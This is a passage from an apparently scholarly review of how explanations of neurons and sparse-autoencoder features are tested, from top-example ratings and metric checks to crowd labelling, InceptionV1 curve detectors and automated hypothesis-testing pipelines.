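The highlighting in the intruder task may also have given raters a cue that has little to do with the concept. The marked tokens in the four genuine snippets are those that activated the feature, while those in the intruder are chosen at random. If the genuine snippets all have a noun marked and the intruder has "of", a rater could pick out the intruder without knowing what the nouns have in common. Paulo and Belrose report no control that measures how much this helped raters.

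### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Forced choice should produce fewer false negatives than asking for a theme, because participants can use a resemblance they can't name. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right image, and could not say how they had done it. Some of those answers may reflect a real concept that is hard to describe. Others may come from a cue, such as colour, that happens to separate the two photographs. The score alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

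False positives are harder to rule out. If a participant thinks the invented neuron responds to names of months, when it actually fires on dates that include the day, they would still correctly choose "Rent is due by 1 June" over "The engine failed twice". Exposing the mistake would take a pair in which both sentences name a month, such as "Rent is due by 1 June" and "August is hot here". The weakly activating input in these tests can act as a counterexample, but it comes from the far end of the activation range and is rarely a near miss. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel describe the same problem with a unit for feathers, whose most strongly activating photographs would probably all show birds.

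Polysemantic units can pass too. If the references for Olah and colleagues' neuron include both cat faces and the fronts of cars, a participant who sees a new photograph of a cat will choose it without knowing why the cars are there. A unit that has one clear trigger at its highest activations and a mixture of triggers at lower ones can also score perfectly, because most of these tests don't cover the lower activations.

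Less extreme inputs would catch some of these units, but they might not include near misses. "August is hot here" doesn't activate the date neuron, so a researcher who selects inputs by activation has no reason to choose it over any other sentence that doesn't. To find it, the researcher has to guess what the participant has in mind, and so needs an explanation to test.

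## Ratings that cover weak as well as strong activations

A neuron's second meaning is most likely to appear when it fires weakly, and the ratings and forced-choice tests described so far mostly left out weak firings. Elhage and colleagues had hoped this would matter little, because a neuron with one clear meaning when it fires most strongly would usually keep that meaning when it fires weakly. Further experiments made them less hopeful, so they added the caveat to their paper. They still thought it useful to know when a neuron's top examples share one clear meaning, because this may show that the neuron represents one feature more strongly than any other. But they no longer recommended the measure for designing monosemantic models.

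### The neuron for "left" and "right"

The original paper already contained a warning. Elhage and colleagues compared examples from across the activation range of various SoLU neurons before and after the extra layer norm. For neurons that seemed interpretable, many more examples did not fit the apparent meaning after the layer norm, especially among the weak activations.

To check this impression, one author took a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right", particularly when they describe parts of the body. The author sorted about a thousand examples from before and after the layer norm by whether they fitted that description. After the layer norm, unrelated inputs were much more common at low activations. This was an informal test of one neuron by one person who did not work blind, though Elhage and colleagues thought the effect was too striking to be due to bias.

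An invented example shows how the layer norm could do this. Suppose a layer has four neurons. The first has its own feature, the word "left", which gives the layer inputs of 4, 0, 0 and 0. Another feature, recipes, is spread over the first two neurons and gives inputs of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The layer norm subtracts the average of the four outputs and divides by their standard deviation.

| Feature present | First neuron's input | Output of SoLU | Output after the layer norm |
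|---|---|---|---|
| "Left" | 4 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| Recipes | 1 | 0.37 | 1.0 |

The raters in the blinded study looked at activations from before the layer norm. There, this neuron responds ten times as strongly to "left" as to recipes, so all its top examples would contain "left". The later layers receive the values after the layer norm, where the signal for recipes is more than half as strong as the signal for "left".

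Even the tenfold difference is partly arbitrary. SoLU divides all of a layer's outputs by a common total, and the layer norm then cancels that division. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model without the division would behave identically. Without it, the first neuron in the example would respond 80 times as strongly to "left" as to recipes, and would look even cleaner.

A design change can therefore raise the share of neurons that raters quickly judge interpretable without giving each neuron a single meaning. It only has to push all but one of a neuron's features down into the activation range that raters do not look at. This may explain some of the rise from 35 to 60 per cent in the blinded study. Elhage and colleagues believed that SoLU had made some features much easier to study, including in the first layer, where they had made almost no progress before. They also suspected that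 it had made many other features harder to find than in an ordinary model, and worried that someone who looked only at SoLU's outputs would believe they understood everything.

### A rubric applied at eleven levels of activation

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic ran a new human evaluation that covered the whole range of activation strengths. They studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and trained sparse autoencoders on those neurons' activations. Most of their analysis concerns one autoencoder with 4,096 features. They left out 460 features that never fired or fired on fewer than one token in a million.

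One of the authors, Adam Jermyn, scored a random selection of neurons and features without knowing which were which. For each one, the researchers divided the range between zero and the highest activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled evenly from them. Jermyn first formed an explanation from examples at all levels, together with the output tokens that the neuron or feature made more likely. He then scored individual intervals against that explanation, using this rubric:

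| What the annotator rated | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the explanation | 0–3 |
| How well the strongly activating tokens in the examples fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the output tokens made more likely fit it | 0–3 |
| Whether any output tokens that do not fit are clearly separated from the rest by the size of the effect | 0–1 |
| How specific the explanation is | 0–3 |

The highest possible total is 14, because the fourth item does not apply when all the output tokens fit. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and features. The median feature interval scored 12, and the researchers regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, which means Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it.

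That zero is compatible with the earlier ratings, in which people found about 35 per cent of ordinary neurons interpretable. If raters can find no explanation for 65 per cent of neurons, the median neuron will score 0 whether or not the other 35 per cent are false positives. Measuring how many verdicts change when raters see weak firings would require rating the same neurons both ways, which Bricken and colleagues did not do.

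Their comparison between neurons and features is more secure, even though it depends on one person's judgement. The researchers also had Anthropic's language model Claude write explanations and use them to predict activations on new text, and its predictions were better for features than for neurons. When Claude used the explanations to identify the output tokens that a unit promotes, it was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

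The features were also less specific at low activations. One of them responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13 per cent of the model's training text. Of the tokens that activate this feature, 81 per cent are in Arabic script, so the explanation "Arabic script" has a recall of 0.81. The proportion in Arabic script rises from 25 per cent among the weakest activations to 98 per cent among those above 5, so someone who saw only the top examples would conclude that the explanation was almost perfect.

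Some of these misfits do not count against an explanation. Another feature responds to DNA sequences, and the researchers tested it with a formula that recognises strings made only of the letters A, T, C and G. At low activations, the feature often fired where the formula found no DNA. When the researchers read a sample of these disagreements, all but two involved real DNA sequences that the formula had missed, for example because a space separated groups of letters. Weak firings that look like a second meaning may be unusual cases of the first, and a person or a better formula is needed to tell the difference.

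Top examples also missed information in the neurons' activations. The autoencoder extracted an Arabic feature from the 512 neurons, so their activations must distinguish Arabic script from other text. Yet when Bricken and colleagues searched each neuron's 20 top examples for Arabic script, they found only one snippet, from a neuron whose other top examples were nearly all in English.

### Checking the measure itself

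Jermyn's rubric relies on one person's sense of how well an explanation fits. Researchers who know which inputs match the explanation can calculate a score instead, but the result depends on the formula. Oikarinen and colleagues examined 18 such measures, covering 19 published evaluation methods, with two simple tests. They started with labels showing which inputs contain a concept that a neuron detects. In the missing labels test, they deleted half of these labels at random, as if the explanation were too narrow. In the extra labels test, they added wrong labels, as if it were too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases.

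Suppose a neuron fires on 100 of 10,000 inputs and its explanation matches exactly those 100. The table shows how four measures change when we remove 50 of the correct labels or add 100 wrong ones.

| Labels | Recall | Precision | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half of the correct ones removed | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 100 wrong ones added | 1 | 0.50 | 0.995 | 0.70 |

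Recall does not change when we add wrong labels, because it depends only on the inputs that make the neuron fire. Precision does not change when we remove correct labels at random, because the neuron still fires on all the inputs that remain labelled. Correlation falls in both cases. Oikarinen and colleagues found that only five of the 18 measures passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall), the area under the precision–recall curve, and intersection over union (the number of inputs that are labelled and make the neuron fire, divided by the number that meet at least one of those conditions). They regard passing as a minimum requirement rather than proof that a measure is good.

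Among the earlier kinds of evidence, ratings of top examples correspond to the recall column of these results, though they cover only the strongest firings. The forced-choice tests on image networks are close to the AUC column. AUC is the chance that an explanation fits a randomly chosen firing input better than a randomly chosen silent one, counting ties as half. When the concept is rare, wrong labels barely change AUC, because a randomly chosen silent input seldom has one. The forced-choice tests have the same near-miss problem.

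A good formula can still fail on the wrong inputs. OpenAI's 2023 scores for GPT-4's explanations used correlation, but on a mixture of top examples and random text. Ten random inputs from the example above would include one of the 100 wrong labels only about a tenth of the time, so the score would usually stay perfect. Bricken and colleagues note that for a unit that seldom fires, this mixture mainly tests whether an explanation distinguishes strong activations from zero. They drew half of their own test examples from across the activation range.

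Correlation takes the whole range of activations into account, but not equally. For the ten snippets used to illustrate the invented date neuron, "names of months" has a correlation of 0.49 with the activations, while "dates that include the day" scores 0.87. The second explanation matches every firing and nothing else, but a yes-or-no label cannot distinguish an activation of 9.1 from one of 1.4. "Dates with the day and the month's name" scores 0.99, even though it misses the invoice dated 14/03/2021. Leaving out that weak firing improves the score because correlation falls when a weak firing gets the same label as a strong one. Researchers who want to find every input that makes a neuron fire should therefore report precision and recall as well.

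### Buying labels from crowd workers

Calculating a correlation requires labels for inputs on which the neuron is weak or silent, and for most neurons these make up nearly the whole dataset. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, developed a way to collect these labels from paid online workers. Each worker sees an explanation and 15 images, and selects the images that contain the concept it describes. The researchers then compare these labels with the neuron's activations. Workers never see the neuron's top examples as a group, so a chance resemblance among those examples cannot mislead them.

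The published version of the study, from the 2026 computer vision conference CVPR, differs from the 2025 preprint in its numbers of raters and inputs, its costs and its estimate of how often workers make mistakes, which rose from 13 per cent to about 23 per cent. All figures here are from the published version.

Labelling a full set of 50,000 images for one explanation would cost about $600, and doing so for a few thousand neurons could cost $1 million. Labelling a random sample would cost less, but the sample may contain no examples of a rare concept, which would make it impossible to calculate a correlation. If 50 of the 50,000 images contain the concept, a random sample of 180 has an 84 per cent chance of including none of them.

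The researchers used importance sampling instead, which means choosing informative images more often and then giving them less weight to compensate. The correlation is an average over all *n* images:

ρ = (1/*n*) Σ *ā*ᵢ*c̄*ᵢ

Here *ā*ᵢ is the neuron's activation on image *i* and *c̄*ᵢ is the label, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An image whose product *ā*ᵢ*c̄*ᵢ is close to zero barely affects the result. The most precise estimate for a given sample size comes from choosing each image with a probability proportional to the size of that product:

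*q*\*(*x*ᵢ) ∝ |*ā*ᵢ*c̄*ᵢ|

The labels are unknown before the workers supply them, so the researchers replaced them with guesses from SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a piece of text matches an image. They then mixed the resulting probabilities with those of ordinary random sampling, *p*:

*q*(*x*) = (1 − γ)*q*_SigLIP(*x*) + γ*p*(*x*), with γ = 0.2

Each sampled image is weighted by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). In the example with 50 relevant images, suppose SigLIP assigns a quarter of its total probability to those 50. About 36 of 180 draws would then be relevant images, compared with an average of 0.18 under random sampling, and each would count for about one two-hundredth as much as it would in a random sample. Mixing in random sampling gives every image at least a fifth of its usual chance of selection, so images that SigLIP wrongly scores as irrelevant can still enter the sample, and no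 weight can exceed 5. The researchers report that the method reaches the same accuracy with about a thirteenth as many images.

Workers' errors are especially harmful for rare concepts. If workers with a 23 per cent error rate each labelled a share of the 50,000 images, they would correctly mark about 38 of the 50 relevant ones and wrongly mark about 11,500 others. A perfect explanation for a neuron that fires only on those 50 images would then have a correlation of about 0.04. The Rogan–Gladen formula describes the same effect, in which false positives outnumber true positives when the true share of positives is low.

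To reduce this noise, the researchers collect several ratings per image and use Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that the concept is really there. If π is the probability before anyone has rated the image, η is the error rate and *k* of *m* workers say yes, the estimate is

*c* = π(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ / [π(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ + (1 − π)ηᵏ(1 − η)ᵐ⁻ᵏ]

In the simplest version, π is 0.05 for every image. If two of three workers say yes, a majority vote would count the concept as present, but the formula gives only a 15 per cent probability that it is. Three yeses out of three give 66 per cent. In a second version, SigLIP estimates π separately for each image. If its estimate is 0.8, two yeses out of three give 93 per cent.

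This formula assumes that raters make their mistakes independently, as do the latent class models of medical tests. Some of the workers' disagreement came from carelessness and some from unclear concepts, where raters are more likely to make the same mistakes. Agreement among the workers was low in the main study, at 0.19 to 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In a separate test with clearer concepts, the workers reached 0.40 and three of the authors reached 0.77.

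The main study covered 100 neurons in each of two image networks, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, with explanations from five automated methods. Three workers labelled each of 180 images per explanation. Each explanation cost $2.16 to evaluate, or $2,160 for all 1,000. The researchers estimate that reaching the same accuracy with random sampling and majority votes would have cost about $90,000. The 540 labels for one explanation take about nine minutes of work, a few times as long as the quick looks in the SoLU study.

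### Which explanations did best

Before paying any workers, the researchers used SigLIP alone to compare a larger group of methods and choose the best five. The table gives the average correlation for those five, estimated first from SigLIP alone and then from the workers' ratings combined with SigLIP's.

| Method | SigLIP alone, ResNet-50 | SigLIP alone, vision transformer | Workers and SigLIP, both networks |
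|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| INVERT | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| MAIA | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| DnD | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The best-performing method in the crowd study comes from *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024), which proposes describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "dog" and "pet". For a fair comparison, the study allowed it only one concept per neuron. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes its lead to being the only method compared that tries to explain the entire activation range. MAIA and DnD, which use large language models to write descriptions, did no better than simpler methods. They focus on strongly activating images, and their explanations tended to be too specific.

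The size of the lead is less certain than the table suggests. Linear Explanations used SigLIP to find its concepts, and SigLIP also supplied the starting probabilities for the ratings, so the method and its test may share some mistakes. When every image had the same starting probability, Linear Explanations still came first, but its average was 0.11 against 0.10 for CLIP-Dissect, and the difference was not statistically significant on either network. Two of the study's researchers had also developed both methods. The ranking supports explaining the whole range of activations, but CLIP-Dissect came second using only the 100 most strongly activating images.

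All the scores are low. A correlation of 0.2 means that the explanation accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activation. Allowing more concepts helped considerably. On ResNet-50 with SigLIP labels, Linear Explanations scored 0.38 with an average of between four and five concepts per neuron, compared with 0.24 for a single concept. So at least some of these neurons respond to several things that one phrase cannot capture.

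### Do weak activations matter to the network?

Rating weak activations is worthwhile only if they influence what a network does. Bricken and colleagues defend their Arabic feature by arguing that mistakes about strong activations matter most, because a feature's effect on the output of a one-layer model is roughly proportional to its activation. They consider this link plausible but not proven for deeper models. One can allow for the greater effect of strong activations by weighting each input by its activation when calculating how often an explanation fits. A second, practical argument for ignoring weak activations is that anyone using a neuron as a detector can discard everything below a high threshold.

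Oikarinen and Weng tested the claim on ResNet-50. They set the activation of one neuron at a time to zero and measured how much this changed the network's accuracy and loss on each of 50,000 images. They then added up the sizes of these changes and calculated what share came from the images that activated the neuron most.

| Images included, strongest first | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
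| 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 10% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 31% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 77% |

An image among the top 100 has nearly eight times as much effect as the average image, so Bricken and colleagues' point about individual activations holds here too. But there are so many other images that the top 100 contribute almost nothing to the total effect. The top tenth of images accounts for 39 per cent of the effect in the last group of layers and 12 per cent in the first layer.

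The experiment probably overstates the importance of weak activations. If a neuron's activation is usually around 0.4, later layers may depend on that level, so setting it to zero would disturb them even on images where the neuron provides no information. Replacing the activation with its average would have avoided this. Oikarinen and Weng also summed the absolute changes, so thousands of tiny, random effects count as influence. Neurons in a language model may behave differently, particularly if they are inactive on most tokens.

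SoLU models provide separate evidence that weak activations can contribute to performance. Elhage and colleagues came to believe that the extra layer norm restored the models' performance at least partly by amplifying features that SoLU had suppressed. They called their evidence circumstantial, and the layer norm may also have made the models easier to train.

How much weak activations matter also depends on what the explanation is for. In ResNet-50, Oikarinen and Weng found one neuron that responds to different kinds of birds at different activation levels, so someone who saw only its top examples would still have the right general idea. Another neuron responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. "Snow" might be a good enough explanation for finding pictures of ski slopes, but someone who switched that neuron off to stop the network from relying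 on snow could also change how it classifies dogs.

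## Single neurons verified by many methods

Rating a neuron across its whole activation range can show that an explanation fits both weak and strong firings, but not why the neuron fires. A photograph that contains a curve also contains colours, textures and objects, any of which could be the real trigger. Deep verification tries to rule out these alternatives one at a time, using methods that would each fail in a different way.

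The example that Elhage and colleagues give is the work of Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, who studied ten neurons in InceptionV1 in 2020 and 2021. All ten are in an early layer called 3b, and each appears to detect curves at a different orientation. The researchers expected this to take a week, but it took months. They began by splitting the statement that these neurons detect curves into four claims:

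- **Causality:** curves make the neurons fire, rather than something that tends to accompany curves.
- **Generality:** the neurons respond to curves of many radii, whatever their colour, brightness or texture.
- **Purity:** the neurons have no meaningful second function.
- **Family:** together, the neurons cover all orientations.

### Clocks or curves?

Most of the detailed work concerned neuron 379 of layer 3b (3b:379). Many of the photographs that activate it most strongly show clocks, so someone who saw only these could easily conclude that it detects clocks. Looking at more clocks would not correct the mistake, because the rim of a round clock always includes the curve the neuron responds to.

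Feature visualisation provided the first evidence against this rival explanation. Because the program changes an image only in ways that raise the neuron's activation, something that merely accompanies the real trigger should not appear. The resulting images always showed curves, even when the researchers set the program to favour images that differed from each other. A second, equally strong trigger is therefore unlikely, but the method could have missed a weaker one.

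The researchers then used attribution to find which part of a photograph excites the neuron. The input to 3b:379 is a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer, so multiplying an earlier neuron's activation by its weight gives that neuron's contribution. For example, a neuron with activation 5 and weight 2 contributes 10, while one with activation 3 and weight 0.1 contributes 0.3. When the researchers drew the patterns that the main contributors respond to, they saw the curves in the photographs. This result is direct evidence against the explanation "clocks", because it separates the rim from the rest of the clock.

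### More than 800 images labelled by hand

The researchers sampled images from the neuron's whole range to check whether weaker activations followed a different rule. The neuron fires when its input is above zero, which happens in about 11 per cent of cases. Clear curves produced the strongest activations, and curves that were too flat, slightly rotated or otherwise imperfect produced weak ones. Inputs near zero mostly came from straight lines or images without arcs, and the most negative inputs came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

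People who know an image's activation may see the curve they expect, so Cammarata labelled more than 800 images without seeing their activations. The images came in equal numbers from bands 100 activation units wide, and the possible labels were "curve", "imperfect curve", "unrelated" and "opposing curve". The labels separated cleanly by activation, so the pattern was not just a result of the labeller knowing the activations.

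Equal sampling makes the result look better, however, because it overrepresents strong firings, which are very rare. After weighting the labels by how often each activation occurs, the researchers found that the neuron fired weakly or not at all on most images labelled as curves. Taken at face value, this would mean that the explanation "curves" has low precision (or low recall in the researchers' usage, which treats the neuron as the detector).

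They declined to publish a precision–recall curve because labelling errors could dominate it. Suppose that 1,000 of a million image patches contain a curve and the neuron fires on all 1,000, so its true recall is 100 per cent. If the neuron is silent on 890,000 other patches and the labeller wrongly marks 1 per cent of those as curves, the 8,900 false curves reduce the measured recall to 1,000/9,900, or about 10 per cent.

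The researchers instead calculated how much of the neuron's expected activation comes from curves. This is a version of recall in which each input counts in proportion to its activation *a*ᵢ:

share = (sum of *a*ᵢ over matching inputs) / (sum of *a*ᵢ over all inputs)

For the invented date neuron, "names of months" has an ordinary recall of 80 per cent. The four snippets it matches have a total activation of 32.8 out of 34.2, so its weighted recall is 96 per cent. The weighting assumes that an activation twice as large has about twice the effect on later layers. The researchers considered this assumption conservative, because some later operations pass on only the largest value in a region.

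Images labelled as curves or imperfect curves made up 55 per cent of the expected activation of 3b:379. The other 45 per cent came from images labelled as something else, a large share for a neuron thought to have one function. The researchers attributed this to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. For the true share of curves and imperfect curves to be 90 per cent, labelling errors would have to account for 35 of the 45 points.

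There were certainly some errors in the labels. Attribution showed faint curves in many of the images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves. After hours of looking at arcs, he was seeing afterimages and could no longer tell whether a subtle curve was real. The researchers suggested that the neuron was better than a person at detecting curves. But attribution can't fully settle whether the faint curves were real. It shows what neurons in the previous layer responded to, and if those neurons misfired on a texture, the attribution image would show a curve there too. The labels and attribution together make a common second trigger unlikely, but the purity claim is less secure than the claim about causality.

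### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

If the ten neurons detect the same shape at different angles, rotating a photograph should shift the activation from one neuron to the next. The researchers rotated photographs that activated each neuron and found that every neuron had a preferred range of angles. As one stopped firing, another started. A neuron that responded to texture or colour would have kept firing as the photographs turned.

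Photographs allow only a few controlled changes, so the researchers also drew curves with chosen orientations and radii. Some of these drawings, which had no clock, fur or background that could explain the response, raised 3b:379's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The neuron also still responded when the colour changed and whether or not the shape was filled in, which supports the generality claim.

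A neuron that responds to any shape with the right orientation could have passed all these tests. To check, the researchers drew angles made of two straight lines. These activated the neuron somewhat, especially when one line ran in the direction of the curve that activates it most. When the researchers rounded the corner in steps, the activation rose at each one, so the neuron responds more strongly to curves than to angles.

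In the drawings, tiny changes in a curve's orientation or radius sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations. So although "detects curves" summarises the neuron's behaviour well, it doesn't predict the response to every curve.

Controlled tests with drawn shapes can mislead too. In these tests, a neuron in the next layer, 4a:406, looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, but it also responded to curves at two other angles, which was puzzling. Ordinary photographs suggested a better explanation, that the neuron detects the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle.

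### Rebuilding the detector from its weights

The remaining arguments do not depend on choosing the right images. Olah and colleagues describe how the weights build a curve detector from simpler ones in the layer before. Each simple detector connects to the full one through a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each position. The positive weights in the grid form the shape of the curve if the two detectors respond to similar orientations, and the weights along the curve are negative if they respond to opposite ones. The full detector thus responds to small pieces of suitable curve at each point along its length.

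*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) tested this account by setting all the weights of a small network by hand. The network's curve neurons responded to drawn curves much as the natural ones do, across a range of radii and orientations. If the account were wrong about a major part of the mechanism, the hand-set neurons would probably have behaved differently. But the published comparison used drawn curves, so it could not show whether the natural neurons also respond to something else in photographs.

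Olah and colleagues found no sign of a second trigger in the weights, but they did not understand the role of many small weights. They also found that the later neurons that use the curve detectors include detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. This is evidence that the network uses these neurons for curves.

The researchers concluded only what these methods could establish: curves make the neurons fire, each neuron responds most strongly to curves in a particular orientation, and any other trigger must be either rare or weak.

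### Curve detectors since 2021

The ten neurons did not cover every orientation equally well and left two large gaps. The researchers thought "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two very different orientations, helped to fill these gaps.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same network and found features for several of the missing curve orientations. Gorton also examined the double-curve neuron 3b:359, which split mainly into two features for single curves and one for double curves. Training the autoencoder with a stronger penalty on activations weakened the double-curve feature and strengthened the other two, which suggests the neuron is polysemantic. Gorton presents these as examples rather than a systematic survey.

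*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports curve features in a different kind of network, a vision transformer. Each of these second-layer features responds to curves at a particular angle, and together they span the full range of angles.

A more recent result suggests that the individual neuron may not be the right thing to count. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), who include Cammarata, looked for groups of directions instead of single ones. One group stayed active for curves at every orientation, and the position of the activation within the group indicated the orientation. Three patterns of variation accounted for 89 per cent of the variance as the angle changed. Fel and colleagues conclude that the neurons and Gorton's features are both fragments of a single continuous representation.

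This does not refute the explanation of 3b:379, which still fires on curves near its preferred angle. It does affect a count of interpretable neurons, because ten neurons counted as successes might all represent the same thing. However, the method assumes that concepts come in groups of directions, so finding such a group is not independent proof that the network treats it as a unit.

### Simple explanations that are hard to guess

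The idea of curve detectors was easy to come up with because people already knew that animal brains contain them. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons in InceptionV1 whose function was harder to guess, and which had at first confused Olah and colleagues. These neurons fire when one side of a patch has a fine pattern and the other a coarse one.

The photographs that most strongly activate one of these neurons include the lattice of a microphone, a hummingbird's head, the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick and the text of a watermark. A rater who looked for a common object would find none and reject the neuron. A rater who noticed that many of the photographs show a sharp object against a blurred background might write "edges of objects". That label would also be wrong, because the neurons fire at changes of pattern even where no object ends.

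To test the explanation, the researchers drew images with a different frequency on each side, then varied the angle between the two sides and the ratio of the frequencies. Each neuron responded most strongly to a limited range of angles, and together they covered the full circle. The weights also supported the explanation, since all fifteen neurons take their main inputs from the same two groups of earlier neurons, one for fine patterns and one for coarse patterns, arranged on opposite sides. Of the 20 neurons in the next layer with the strongest connections to this family, eight help detect boundaries. Similar neurons exist in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, at about the same relative depth.

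The case shows how a false negative can arise, but not how often, because nobody recorded blinded verdicts on these neurons before the researchers knew the answer.

Some neurons in language models have explanations that are just as easy to miss. Elhage and colleagues found a neuron in one of their larger models that appears to fire on numbers only when they count people. A rater might conclude that it fires on numbers in general, or see no connection between the surrounding sentences. If the 64-layer model has more concepts of this kind, that would be one reason raters accepted a lower share of its SoLU neurons.

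### Evidence from a neuron's outputs

A separate check is to see which tokens a neuron makes more or less likely, by multiplying its output weights by the matrix that converts the model's final state into token scores. This is simplest in a one-layer model, because no later layer can change the neuron's effect.

Elhage and colleagues used output weights to check a neuron that seemed to fire on base64, a way of writing binary data as a long string of letters and digits. The neuron promotes fragments with an odd mixture of capitals and small letters and suppresses common English words, which is what a model should predict in the middle of a base64 string. If the neuron had instead responded to web addresses, which often contain such strings, it should also have promoted the ordinary parts of addresses. Output weights are useful because they don't depend on which snippets the researchers read.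 However, they can't rule out other triggers, and the extra layer norm in SoLU models makes the calculation approximate.

In deeper models, checking a neuron's outputs can correct an explanation that its top examples would support. One neuron in a final layer fires on the token "st" and promotes "rag" as the next token, which helps the model write "stragglers". Another fires on "n" and promotes "app", for "nappies". An explanation such as "the token 'st'" would describe when the first neuron fires but omit its effect on the next token.

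A neuron's strongest activations can show no obvious pattern even when its other activations do. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) examines neurons in OLMo-7B, a language model that calculates each neuron's activation by multiplying two numbers, either of which can be positive or negative. The output weights of one final-layer neuron closely match the word "again". Its largest positive activations occurred when both numbers were positive, but Gerstner and Schütze saw no obvious pattern in that case. When both numbers were negative, as in 17 per cent of the neuron's activations, "again" was often the correct or a plausible next word, for example after "once".

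A rater who saw only the strongest positive firings would have rejected this neuron. In the most common case, which accounted for 68 per cent of activations, the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The remaining combination had no clear pattern. The explanation "promotes 'again'" is therefore correct for only part of the neuron's behaviour, and whether the rejection would be a false negative depends on how much of that behaviour an explanation must cover.

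In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of evidence on a larger scale. They sampled 2,560 neurons from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, 80 from each layer, and thousands of sparse autoencoder features from other models. A language model wrote separate descriptions of each unit based on the inputs that activated it most, the tokens its weights promote, and the tokens whose scores changed most when the researchers amplified it.

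The researchers then tested each description in two ways. In the input test, another model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and the description passed if the unit's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, the researchers amplified the unit and two random others while the model generated text. A judge then picked the text that fitted the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

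Input-based descriptions did better on the input test and output-based ones on the output test, often by wide margins. Combining the two sources usually gave the best results. Even so, the success rate on the output test reached only about 45 to 50 per cent for units in feed-forward layers. The descriptions may have been poor, or amplifying one such unit may change the text too little for a judge to notice.

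Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read both descriptions for 100 sparse autoencoder features that had passed the tests. The descriptions were similar for 41 of them. For 23, the outputs suggested a broader version of the same concept, and for another 23 the two descriptions made sense together. One feature in the paper fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war, which fits phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". For the last 13, the descriptions were not clearly related. Someone who read only the top examples would have understood many of these features incompletely, but the proportions might differ for neurons.

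Outputs can provide a starting point when there are no top examples. Autoencoder features that never fire on the dataset are called "dead". Using tokens and sentences suggested by the output weights, Gur-Arieh and colleagues activated 62 per cent of a sample of dead features from the model's main pathway, but only 9 per cent of those from feed-forward layers. They tried about 1,600 prompts on each feature and counted a single firing as success. The result shows that many of these features can fire, but not that their descriptions are right.

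### Programs that run the experiments

Several groups have automated the cycle of proposing and testing explanations to cover more neurons. In *SAGE* (2025), one language model proposes explanations for a sparse autoencoder feature and another writes text to test them. Other models examine the resulting activations and decide whether to accept, reject or refine each explanation, and the cycle repeats until one is accepted.

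Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, did something similar for image networks. Their system, SIEVE, takes the 20 images that activate a neuron most strongly, crops each to the part that activates it and sorts the crops into groups. It proposes concepts for each group, generates new pictures of each concept and measures how reliably they activate the neuron. For one neuron in ResNet-18, the top images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Pictures of the first had an activation rate of 0.26 and pictures of the second 0.98, so the first explanation was false even though it had looked plausible from the top images.

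In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, SIEVE's concepts had an average activation rate of 86 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for CLIP-Dissect, the next best method. SIEVE had an advantage because it uses the same measure to choose its explanations. It also screens out neurons whose strongest activations do not stand out enough from their typical ones. In the final layer, where each neuron represents a known class, the two methods' descriptions were about equally close to the correct class.

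The activation rate resembles precision, so the label "curly-haired poodles" could score perfectly for a neuron that responds to any curly coat. Neither this test nor the top examples include near misses like those the researchers drew for curves. MAIA, which did no better than simpler methods in the crowd workers' study, also designs its own experiments on each neuron.

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to the brain in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, studying 438 neurons from V1, the first visual area of the macaque cortex, and 205 from V4, a later one. They used digital twins, which are networks trained to predict how each neuron responds to an image. For each neuron, a language model compared descriptions of the 15 images with the highest predicted responses and the 15 with the lowest, then wrote an explanation. An image generator then made new images from the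 explanation.

The new pictures drove 96 per cent of the V4 neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, while random images did so for about 10 per cent. Pictures intended to suppress the neurons worked for 98 per cent in V4 but only 56 per cent in V1, perhaps because what suppresses a V1 neuron is hard to describe in words. All these responses were predictions from the digital twins. If a twin is wrong about a neuron, the images selected using it will suggest a wrong explanation, and its predictions will then appear to confirm that explanation.

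### How researchers chose the neurons

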